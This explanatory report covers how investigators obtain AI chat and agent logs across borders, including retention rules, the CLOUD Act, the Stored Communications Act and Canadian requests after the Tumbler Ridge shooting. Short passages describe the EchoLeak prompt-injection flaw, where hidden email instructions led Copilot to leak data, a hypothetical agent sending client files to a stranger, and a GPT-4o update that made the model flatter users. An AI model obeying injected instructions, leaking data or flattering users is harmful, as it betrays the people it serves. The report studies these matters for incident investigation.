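# Cross-border access to AI interaction logs for safety investigations and incident response

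## AI interaction logs and the barriers to sending them abroad

An AI interaction log records what people or other software sent to an AI system and what the system answered or did. It includes the system's calls to outside tools and, if the company keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Police, regulators and safety researchers seek these logs, often from companies in other countries, when someone has used an AI system to do harm or when the system has done harm that nobody asked for.

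Suppose an accounting firm in Lyon gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) access to its email, and the agent sends client files to a stranger. A French investigator wants to know whether an employee told it to, an incoming email carried hidden instructions, or the model misread its task. The firm can produce the outgoing message, but the record of what the model read and how it reasoned may be held by a company in California or on a rented server in Ireland, or it may not exist. If the investigator can't get that record, the reason may be mundane, such as an expired log, rather than privacy law or rules about where data must be stored.

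### What companies keep, and for how long

The most familiar record is a consumer's conversation with a chatbot, including the prompts, the replies and any uploaded files. The company that runs the chatbot holds it, usually under an account that can be traced to a person. The record also includes what the company has inferred about the user from earlier chats, according to *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), a summary of a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a membership body concerned with privacy and free expression.

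According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved conversation stays on the account until the user deletes it or an employer's retention policy removes it. OpenAI then schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. It may keep temporary chats, which never appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days. For its business products, Anthropic also clears deleted conversations from its back-end systems within 30 days. An investigator therefore has about a month to request a chat after a suspect deletes it, and a foreign request can easily take longer than that to reach the right office. Some traces may survive deletion. Cross-Border Data Forum's *New Study* describes a comparison of five chatbots in which most providers trained on consumer chats by default and kept internal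 data pipelines running even after users had deleted their messages. It is unclear whether anyone could still link that material to a named person.

Investigators may also have the text and need to identify the person who wrote it. Abdalla describes a US child-safety case in which a user had shared some ChatGPT prompts with an undercover officer, and the government sought to identify whoever had typed them.

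The records of one agent's work on a single task can be held by several companies and expire on different dates. When other companies' software uses a model through OpenAI's API, OpenAI stores two kinds of data. The first is abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and which OpenAI keeps for up to 30 days by default. The second is "application state", the data a feature needs to work, which OpenAI keeps for a period that depends on the feature. It keeps the state of its agents service until the customer deletes it, but discards the working files in a hosted container when the container expires. Anything the agent sends to an outside tool server falls under the terms of that server's operator. Large customers can also get compliance logs, but OpenAI keeps those for 30 days, so customers who want them for longer have to download them.

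Agent logs can contain more private material than chat logs, because an agent with access to a mailbox or browser may pick up messages, screenshots and login credentials. But they may be less useful for identifying the user. If the account belongs to an accounting firm in Lyon, for example, the provider may not know which employee typed the instruction, and the investigator would have to ask the firm.

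Safety records are the classifier flags, reviewers' notes, and decisions to ban a user or call the police that a company adds to a log when it reviews it. The AI company holds these records, typically linked to an account, and can keep them for years after the conversation is deleted. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as breaking its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification score for up to seven. An investigator who asks for the records in the fourth year might learn that a classifier flagged the chat but be unable to find out what the user wrote.

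Test transcripts are logs from evaluations, in which a developer or a government institute gives a model set tasks before or after release. Whoever ran the test has a copy, and the developer may have one too. The transcripts usually contain no real user's data, so privacy law should matter least for these logs, but they can expose trade secrets or methods for misusing a model. The retention periods above are promises to customers and do not cover test transcripts.

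### What it takes to reconstruct an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what someone in the French investigator's position would need to see. It draws on methods from aviation and industrial safety investigations, which trace an accident through a chain of causes, and sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors are the developer's choices of training data, training method, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) and scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hostile text. Cognitive errors occur when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something in its inputs, chooses badly, or carries out a sound choice badly. The term "cognitive" describes the agent's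 behaviour and does not imply a humanlike mind.

They then matched types of evidence to the three groups of causes. A user's prompts are relevant only to contextual factors. The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the log's metadata (times, identifiers, location) are relevant to all three groups. Police who obtain only the user's prompts may have enough evidence for a criminal charge but not enough to explain why the agent acted as it did.

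Their worked example, EchoLeak, resembles the Lyon case. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. The public advisories explain what happened, but not whether Copilot misidentified the hidden text as a real user's request or identified it as foreign and followed it anyway. The two failures would call for different repairs. To determine which occurred, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change records for Microsoft's defences and its patch.

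Even a complete log has limits as evidence. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and some causes can't be seen in any single conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company came to suspect several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator would need OpenAI's records of those changes, and perhaps access to the same model version to reproduce the behavior. The developer would therefore have to keep cooperating after it sent the logs abroad.

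Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete records of every component for an initial period. The period should be longer if something goes wrong, and longer from the start if an agent handles money or dangerous information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent.

### Zero data retention

The framework depends on someone having kept the log, but many business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the AI provider does not keep prompts or responses once it has processed a request. Ezell and colleagues concede that a fuller investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for zero data retention could at least make misuse rarer.

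Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

In 2026 the two largest American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued over whether zero data retention was still safe. Both worried that an attacker could spread a plan over many innocent-looking requests and escape notice if each request was checked separately. Anthropic responded by requiring business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. It called this "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic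 requires data logs*, 2026) and predicted that customers would dislike it.

According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic announced a system that stores retained data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control, and let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until the system was ready. Under Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, 30-day retention still applies to such models unless Anthropic has authorised a customer to use them without it.

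OpenAI had announced a similar design shortly before, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stayed on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that only the customer has. When the system found a risk, OpenAI would learn its category and severity. The customer would get the full alert and could choose to share more.

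An investigator now has to get the log from the customer, because the provider has only an alert. In the Lyon case this could help, since the log might now be in Lyon, where a French order works without foreign help, but it would hinder the investigation if the customer is the suspect.

On 3 December 2026, the US Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the US government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". In the memorandum, Attorney General Todd Blanche tells prosecutors to check whether the files a company kept "permit a reliable account" of what its AI did and of what people did around it, including any instructions and warnings (quoted in Robinson, 2026). He gives zero data retention as an example of a choice they should examine for reasonableness in light of the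 risks. The memorandum's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

The memorandum creates no new legal duty. According to its cover page, quoted in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), it requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure". A company may still buy zero retention, but it should expect to defend that choice if prosecutors are ever deciding whether to charge it, which gives it a real incentive to keep some records. A French investigator gains no right to those records, but it becomes more likely that they exist. It is unclear how US prosecutors will treat a company that kept few records in order to comply with a privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the points to watch.

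### Who is asking

Police have the strongest powers within their own country, where they can usually obtain a production order, which requires a company to hand over specified records, or a preservation order, which requires it to keep existing records while access is decided. To obtain records held abroad, they need either a law that reaches them, such as the US CLOUD Act of 2018 for data that American providers store overseas, or an agreement between states. The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another, usually under a treaty, to collect evidence for it.

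Regulators can often demand information from any company that sells in their market, wherever its headquarters are. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has this role for general-purpose models in the European Union, and the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest of these models to report serious incidents. However, a regulator checks whether a company met its duties and may accept an explanation of what went wrong, while a detective would need the conversation itself.

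AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, usually cannot compel anyone to hand over logs. The British and American institutes examined OpenAI's o1 model before its release in a joint exercise with the company, and their access depends on such cooperation. Another AI company, perhaps one that the same attacker has targeted, has no public authority and can only ask for logs, offer something in return, or sue.

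### Where the log is, who controls it, and who can compel them

Where a log is stored, which company can retrieve it, and which state can give that company orders are three separate questions. For example, a company that can retrieve a log stored in France may be subject to orders from another state.

OpenAI lets approved businesses store their content in Australia, Canada, Japan or several other places. In those three countries, OpenAI promises only to store the content locally, and may process it and hold it temporarily elsewhere. Billing, account and usage data may also stay outside the chosen region. Because OpenAI still runs the service, storing a log in Sydney does not by itself put it beyond the reach of an order addressed to OpenAI in the United States.

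Control over logs can pass to another party without the data moving. If a customer holds the only encryption keys to logs on OpenAI's servers, an order to OpenAI would yield unreadable text, so a useful order would have to go to the customer. The company hosting a model may also be different from the one holding the logs. When Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers to agree to share data with the model's provider.

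OpenAI's terms also require customers who choose a region outside the United States to have approval for special retention controls, and the usual controls exclude their content from the abuse monitoring logs. A foreign investigator who finds nothing might wrongly conclude that the content is missing because it is stored locally, when it was never in those logs.

### Five barriers

Five different things, then, can stand between an investigator and a log.

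1. The log no longer exists. The user deleted it, the retention period ran out, or the company never stored it. No treaty repairs this, and only a preservation order or request that arrives in time can prevent it.
2. The requester has no jurisdiction over the holder. The log exists, but the company is outside the reach of the police force or regulator that wants it. Safety institutes and rival companies are nearly always in this position, even at home.
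3. A law forbids disclosure or transfer. It may be a domestic confidentiality law, such as the US Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits when certain providers may disclose users' communications. It may be a transfer rule, which lets personal data leave a country only on stated conditions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Or it may be a blocking statute, which forbids giving data to foreign authorities without the home state's permission; China has such rules.
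4. The holder invokes confidentiality or simply declines. It cites trade secrets, a contract or its users' trust, or gives no reason. Nothing forbids it to share the log, and nothing the requester can use obliges it to.
5. Data localization keeps the log out of reach. Localization is a legal duty to store data in a given country or to keep a copy there. A duty to keep a copy does not stop a second copy from leaving, so localization is a barrier only when it leaves the requester, or the company the requester can compel, unable to get at the data. A customer who picks a storage region for commercial reasons is not under localization at all.

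More than one of these barriers can apply to the same request, and the reason a company gives may not be the deciding one. If the Lyon log expired in March, a letter in May could correctly cite a transfer rule, but the log would be unavailable even without that rule.

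## The CLOUD Act and requests for data held by US companies

If the Lyon log still exists on the systems of an AI company in California, a French production order has no force there. The investigator needs either an American order or a company that is willing and legally free to help. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) forbids many providers to give users' messages to foreign police, and the CLOUD Act lets the US government lift that ban for partner countries. France is not yet one of them, so the investigator would have to use mutual legal assistance.

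### A request through mutual legal assistance

The steps are much the same for most countries. Geist's *Scoping in the Tech Giants* describes the Canadian version. The federal police send a request to Canada's Department of Justice, which forwards it to the US Department of Justice. American officials obtain an order from a US court and serve it on the company. The data then has to travel back to the Canadian police.

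A US judge can order the disclosure of message content only after finding probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone committed a crime and that the account holds evidence of it. Police in other countries work to different tests. The British test is "necessity and proportionality", which Deedman and Propp consider different from probable cause in form but similar in aim (*The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement*, 2025). US authorities may therefore question a request that would satisfy a judge in the requesting country.

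The best-known estimate of the total delay dates from 2013, when an expert panel that President Obama had appointed to review US surveillance put the average at about ten months. More recently, the law firm McMillan has written of delays of months or even years for Canadian police, and Digital Watch's *USA and UK sign Bilateral Data Access Agreement* gives a maximum of two years. The US Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* attributes the delays to a steep rise in requests for electronic evidence. In many of these cases, the only link to the United States is that an American company holds the data.

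A chat that the suspect deletes would usually disappear long before ten months were up, so the police first need the log preserved. Under the SCA, a provider must preserve existing records for 90 days if a US agency asks, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. Foreign police can ask a US agency to make the request for them, for instance through the contact network of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The statute mentions only one renewal, and 180 days is still shorter than the average in the 2013 estimate, though a provider may agree to hold the records for longer.

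### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The SCA bans companies from giving message content to a foreign government, even when the suspect and the victim are both abroad. In *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*, Salgado (2025) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that a violation can be a felony. Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement and information security team for 13 years, calls the SCA a blocking statute because it prevents these disclosures, although it also restricts disclosure inside the United States. The ban has a respectable purpose. In a policy brief attached to the testimony, Perault and Salgado imagine Iran ordering Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email. Microsoft could refuse because US law forbids it to comply.

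The rules are looser for subscriber data, such as the name on an account, and for transmission data, which shows when and between whom messages passed. Geist explains that US companies may voluntarily disclose both to foreign police. OpenAI could therefore identify an account holder to a Canadian detective without waiting for a US court, but it could also decline. Canadian courts may exclude such information at trial if no judge authorised the request beforehand. A Canadian bill, C-22, would let judges give that authorisation, but the foreign company could still refuse.

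The SCA's emergency exception, as written, does not cover disclosures to foreign police. It lets a provider disclose content to a "governmental entity", defined as a federal, state or local body in the United States, if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. A company that sees a threat to someone in Marseille can give the chat to the FBI, which can warn the French police, but the exception does not let the company send the chat directly to the French police. The company can give them subscriber data and other non-content records, because the SCA lets providers disclose those to anyone who is not a governmental entity under the same definition.

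Users can also consent to disclosure. This helps when the user is the victim, such as someone who received dangerous advice from a chatbot, but a suspect is unlikely to agree.

### Microsoft Ireland and data stored abroad

In December 2013, US investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a Microsoft email account. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016, holding that the Stored Communications Act (SCA) did not require the company to disclose information it controlled but had stored in Ireland (Global Compliance News, 2019).

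The government took the case to the Supreme Court. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Court had ruled, and the Court dismissed the case as moot the following month. The Act settled the point in the government's favour by requiring a covered provider that receives a valid US order to produce the data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is.

If the California company can retrieve the Lyon log from a rented server in Ireland, the server's location does not protect the log from an American prosecutor. A localization law could change this by putting a separate local firm in control of the data. In a memo of 23 November 2026, the US told its diplomats to challenge foreign objections to the CLOUD Act and to raise the matter with their counterparts by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters* (2026). France and the European Union were considering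 protections against foreign legal demands at the time. The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) describes the dispute as one over digital sovereignty, the idea that a state should control data about its own people and institutions.

A US order can also require a provider to do something another country's law forbids. The CLOUD Act has a procedure for this, based on comity, the respect courts give to other countries' laws. The provider has 14 days to ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The provider must reasonably believe that the user is not a US person and does not live in the United States, and that complying would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge weighs both countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face, the importance of the data and whether investigators could get it in a less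 harmful way.

A country qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement and offers providers a similar right of challenge. The EU has no agreement, so a company can't use the procedure when a US order conflicts with Article 48 of the GDPR. It would have to rely on the older comity doctrine, which judges developed case by case and the Act left in place.

### Direct orders from partner countries

The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to sign executive agreements under which foreign police can send orders directly to US providers. The SCA's ban does not apply to those orders, and they do not need approval from a US judge.

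The US Attorney General must first certify that the partner's laws protect privacy and civil liberties. Each order must then meet several conditions:

- It must concern serious crime. In the UK agreement this means an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, according to Nextgov's *US, UK reach CLOUD Act agreement* (2019).
- It must name a specific person, account, device or other identifier, and rest on credible facts.
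- A judge or other independent authority must be able to review it, either beforehand or when someone tries to enforce it.
- It may not intentionally target a US person or anyone in the United States. The US Code's *Executive agreements on access to data by foreign governments* counts citizens and permanent residents as US persons, and also companies incorporated in the United States.

The partner country may not use the orders to infringe freedom of speech, and the agreement may not itself require providers to be able to decrypt data. Congress has 180 days to block a new agreement. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2523*, nobody can challenge the Attorney General's certification in court, but the government must review it every five years.

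The UK agreement also recognises preservation requests and requests for subscriber information, according to the text published by the US Department of Justice. Neither government can use the agreement alone to force the other country's companies to comply. Deedman and Propp explain that it removes the legal barriers to disclosure without creating a duty to disclose. If a company declines, the police have to use mutual legal assistance instead.

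Two CLOUD Act agreements are in force. Britain signed in 2019 and could use its agreement from October 2022. Australia signed in 2021, and its agreement took effect in 2024, though Salgado thought in mid-2025 that it was not yet fully operational. Canada and the EU are negotiating agreements, and Deedman and Propp described both sets of talks as lengthy in June 2025. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* urged Canada in March 2026 to suspend its talks. The EU began negotiating in 2019, paused, and resumed in 2023. It wants access to stored data but, unlike Britain, not to live communications. An EU agreement would probably help the Lyon investigator more than any other change to these rules.

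### How Britain and the United States have used their agreement

In the first two years of the US-UK CLOUD Act agreement, British authorities made 20,142 requests to US providers, and American authorities made 63 to British ones. *First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) examines these US Justice Department figures in detail. The imbalance is unsurprising because few British companies have users around the world, and the United States may not use the agreement to target people in Britain.

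Only 37 of the British requests were overseas production orders, which produce stored data that prosecutors can use in court. The other 20,105 relied on Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, mostly on interception warrants, and British prosecutors can't normally use intercepted material as evidence. Deedman and Propp correct Salgado's conclusion that Britain has used the agreement almost entirely for wiretaps, pointing out that a British interception warrant also covers messages a provider has already stored, and that some US providers can supply nothing else. Many more than 37 requests may therefore have yielded stored messages, but official figures don't list those requests separately.

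British police who want to put a chatbot log before a jury need an overseas production order, which a circuit judge must approve. Police have little experience with these orders. Only the National Crime Agency and the Metropolitan Police, including its counter-terrorism command, used them to obtain data in 2024, according to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) from IPCO, Britain's surveillance overseer. IPCO calls this a "developing capability" and expected more orders in 2025 and 2026.

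British officials credited the agreement with contributing to 368 arrests and identifying 41 threats to life in the first half of 2024. As Salgado points out, the Justice Department's report does not give the share of requests that produced anything useful. There is no published response time either; the Home Office told Parliament that agencies were getting data "more quickly than ever before" (UK Parliament, *UK-US Data Access Agreement*, 2023), but gave no number of days. Britain continued to send mutual legal assistance requests at the same rate as before the agreement.

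Data protection law made some British providers reluctant to answer American requests, because they feared liability under UK law. A UK provider needs a legal basis both for handling the data and for sending it abroad. According to Deedman and Propp, the British government considers the agreement's safeguards sufficient for the transfer, but each provider still has to find its own basis for handling the data. Some British providers asked the US Justice Department for more information than a domestic US order would contain, and US providers likewise asked for more information about British requests. Neither Salgado nor Deedman and Propp count any outright refusals. The problem seems to have been caution about an unfamiliar procedure, which clearer rules could reduce.

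### Weaker review

Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because authorities in both countries review each request. Geist warns that Canadians would lose the foreign court's review under Bill C-22's direct requests for subscriber data. The same applies to CLOUD Act agreements, which also cover message content.

A CLOUD Act agreement with Canada also faces a constitutional objection. Canadian courts have rejected the American doctrine that people lose much of their privacy in information they give to a company. Citizen Lab's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025) therefore warns that an agreement could subordinate Canada's constitution to US law. A Lawfare article replies that Canadian police need faster access to evidence in the most serious cases, and that an agreement with independent oversight would help them more than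 any new surveillance tool.

Britain's experience gives that reply some support. IPCO found high levels of compliance with the agreement in 2024, although the intelligence agencies reported 14 breaches and the police six. It also found that some American companies returned only metadata while others returned messages going back several years, and that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, was giving too little thought to how much it might receive. A US judge might have caught this problem. IPCO now requires every agency to state the period for which it wants stored data. This requirement is a substantial safeguard for a chatbot account, which could hold years of medical and personal questions. But it depends on a well-resourced overseer, and IPCO's budget fell by about 4% for 2025/26.

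Salgado proposes that foreign police notify the US government whenever they send an order to a provider. The government might then have a short period to object, as host states do under the EU's e-Evidence rules. This would restore some of the second review without requiring a full court procedure for every request.

### Pressure on encryption

The sharpest dispute over the UK agreement concerns an order that Britain has neither confirmed nor denied. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly told Apple to make encrypted iPhone backups readable worldwide. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users (IBTimes UK, *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, 2026). In 2026 it began a new legal challenge, which *Apple’s legal action against UK data demands sparks showdown* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes as another transatlantic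 dispute.

Salgado argues that the agreement makes such orders more dangerous, because Britain could use the agreement to collect the backups once they were readable. The Justice Department answers that the power to issue the order comes from British law alone. IPCO adds that the authorities need separate authorisation to collect any data after such an order is issued. Both replies are correct, but neither answers Salgado's main point, which is that weakening a US company's encryption is more useful to Britain if it already has a lawful way to collect the contents.

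AI companies could face similar pressure. British law also allows the government to demand advance notice of changes to a service, which Salgado says might include stronger encryption or a different retention period. If Britain applied this power to a model company, the company might have to give notice before moving to zero data retention or to encryption keys that only the customer holds.

Salgado also says that slow access to US data is one reason some countries have considered data localization laws. A faster legal route might weaken the case for those laws. Salgado wants the United States to consider localization mandates when deciding whether a country qualifies for an agreement.

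### Is a chatbot company a covered provider?

Congress wrote the SCA for the email and data-processing services of 1986. It covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive communications, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. How either definition applies to chatbots was still unsettled in December 2026, when a court ruled on the SCA and ChatGPT.

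There is a fairly strong case that a chatbot is a remote computing service, because the user sends text and the company's computers process it and return a result. The SCA also protects material created by processing what a customer sent, which seems to include a model's reply. But it protects content only if the company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and is not authorised to access it for other services. A company that trains new models on consumers' chats arguably fails this test. If so, the SCA might protect a business customer's logs, which the company has promised not to train on, but not an ordinary consumer's chats.

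A chatbot is harder to classify as a communication service. An email provider carries a message to somebody else, whereas a chatbot company is arguably the recipient. The SCA lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so on this reading the company could release the user's prompts on its own authority. A court might well reject that conclusion because it would leave users with little protection.

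SCA coverage can help or hinder investigators. If the SCA does not cover a chatbot company, it does not stop the company from sending a chat to French police, though privacy law and the company's own promises still might. If the SCA does cover the company, French police must go through an American court to get the content, while British police can use the UK's agreement with the United States. That agreement defines a provider broadly enough to include any private company that lets the public store or process computer data, so most chatbot companies would seem to qualify.

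Agent logs raise a further problem. Suppose a London firm uses an agent that an American start-up built on OpenAI's model. The start-up holds the OpenAI account and is a US person, so British police are not allowed to target that account. They may be able to target the London firm's account with the start-up, but the start-up may not have the model's written reasoning. The restriction on targeting US persons would not be an obstacle if the London firm had its own OpenAI account.

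The requirement to name a specific identifier also limits what an investigator can learn. It works for a detective with one suspect, but someone who wants every log in which an agent made the same dangerous mistake has no particular account to name, because that search starts from the model's behaviour. The UK agreement covers users' data, so it would not reach the developer's own records of how it trained or changed a model.

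### Regulators and safety institutes

A safety regulator without a criminal case can't use this route, because the CLOUD Act allows direct orders only to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute serious crime. Police don't need to have charged anyone, but they do need a suspected or threatened offence. If the Lyon agent simply misread its task, there may have been no crime, and the investigator might need the log to establish whether there was one.

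Mutual legal assistance treaties have a similar limit. Public Safety Canada (2019) complained that even Canada's intelligence service could not use them, because they are for law enforcement only. An AI safety institute is in an even weaker position, because CLOUD Act agreements cover orders issued under domestic law and an institute usually has no power to issue one.

The SCA allows developers to share much of what an institute wants. For example, it does not stop a developer from sending its own test transcripts to an institute in London or Tokyo, since they contain no customer's messages. How it applies to safety records is less clear. A classifier score attached to an account is probably not message content, but a reviewer's note that quotes the chat may be.

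Regulators also have their own powers. A High Court ruling will make it harder for Meta, TikTok and X to resist demands for online safety data from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator (Koopman, 2026, *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling*). A regulator with such powers can ask a foreign company for risk assessments, statistics and explanations without going through the US government. But a British demand for users' actual messages would not lift the SCA's ban, so a covered US company would have to break either British or US law.

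## Canadian requests for ChatGPT records after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The police, the provincial government, the province's privacy commissioner and the victims' families have since sought OpenAI's records by separate routes. Canada has no CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, so none of them could send the company the kind of direct order that British police use.

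### From the ban to OpenAI's letter

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for reporting.

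The people now suing OpenAI claim instead that two employees who reviewed the user's account thought the user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The British Columbia government alleges that the company's leadership rejected such advice. No court has tested these claims. Unlike the chats alone, the reviewers' notes should show who is right, if OpenAI kept them.

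The user got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after the attack, once her name was public, and O'Leary says it then shared the account with law enforcement.

OpenAI also contacted the RCMP, Canada's federal police, after the attack. The RCMP confirmed this, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (20 February 2026). The Wall Street Journal had already reported that OpenAI employees considered alerting the authorities months before the killings. OpenAI replied that it had considered a referral, but that the account did not meet its threshold.

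Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. In a letter two days later, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had requested, so that police would get information quickly when OpenAI decided to report a threat of violence. O'Leary said the company would cooperate with the Tumbler Ridge investigation, but made no general commitment to hand over records when Canadian police ask for them. O'Leary also promised better detection of returning users and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds. In the spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

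### The threshold for reporting a user

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already been changing its referral rules, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria cover users who may be close to committing an attack even if they never discuss its target, means and timing. Under these criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it found that account today.

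One privacy argument against setting a much lower threshold for reporting users to police, even after eight deaths, is that attackers are very rare. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning to kill someone. A review process that caught 45 of them and wrongly flagged only one user in 10,000 would also report about 50,000 innocent people to the police, more than a thousand for every attacker it caught. These numbers are invented, but innocent people would still far outnumber attackers unless false alarms were extremely rare. Human reviewers can reduce false alarms, but they see only text, and a novelist or a frightened teenager may write much the same things as someone planning an attack.

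People wrongly reported could face a police visit, a search or a lasting file, and an armed visit can harm someone in a mental health crisis. Others might stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it could then no longer direct them to help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the privacy at stake as privacy from both companies and governments. If the threshold for reporting were low, company staff would routinely give police private conversations that police would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. A company that reported weak signals to Canada would also find it harder to refuse such reports to a government that regards dissent as a threat to public safety.

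I think this is a good argument against reporting on weak signals.

This objection is weaker against reporting an account that trained reviewers have read and judged dangerous, if that is what happened in June 2025. It hardly applies to requests for records after an attack, when police have a named suspect and need only that person's accounts.

Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report is also in dispute. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's federal privacy commissioner, said the shooting raised the question of what duty companies should have to disclose risks, and that Parliament might take it up (Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*). In California, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the state's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which made psychotherapists responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like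 role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Even if Stacey's analogy succeeds, the threshold for reporting may not be low, because the patient in *Tarasoff* had told his therapist that he meant to kill a readily identifiable woman.

### The police investigation

The RCMP has the strongest powers of the Canadian bodies involved. Premier David Eby said in a B.C. government statement (2026) on 21 February that police were "pursuing orders regarding the preservation of any potential evidence" held by digital companies, including AI companies. Police need a separate production order under Canada's Criminal Code to obtain the records.

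A Canadian judge can probably issue a production order against OpenAI. In 2018 British Columbia's Court of Appeal allowed one against Craigslist, a California company that had only an online presence in the province. Such an order is harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in Canada, and investigators who can't enforce one can fall back on mutual legal assistance, which is slow.

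It is not publicly known how much ChatGPT data the RCMP has received. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the second account, but news reports do not establish whether police have the conversations from either account, or whether they used a production order or a request to the US government. Police may have been able to get some of the data without OpenAI. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark said investigators were reviewing electronic devices and online activity, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. A phone still logged in to ChatGPT could show saved chats, but not what OpenAI's reviewers wrote about them.

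### The province's request

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said on 21 September 2026 that OpenAI had refused the provincial government's request for the shooter's chat history. "We should all be asking them why," she told reporters (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Sharma did not cite any power to compel OpenAI to comply.

OpenAI gave no public reason for refusing. Its statement that day expressed sympathy for the victims and said it remained committed to working with governments and law enforcement. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) bars providers from giving message content to a foreign government, so OpenAI had a solid reason to refuse if the Act covers ChatGPT. If it does not, the company had much more freedom to decide whether to release the records. OpenAI also had a tactical reason to refuse, because the province had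 announced in July that it was preparing to sue, and companies seldom volunteer evidence to a likely plaintiff.

### The privacy commissioner's order

British Columbia's Information and Privacy Commissioner is independent of the provincial government and enforces the province's privacy law for businesses. After news reports linked ChatGPT to the killings, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about its applications' interactions with the shooter. OpenAI did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information.

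OpenAI then applied to the B.C. Supreme Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The office announced the challenge on 27 October, according to OIPC's *Newsroom*. More than eight months after the attack, the office was still trying to get documents it had requested.

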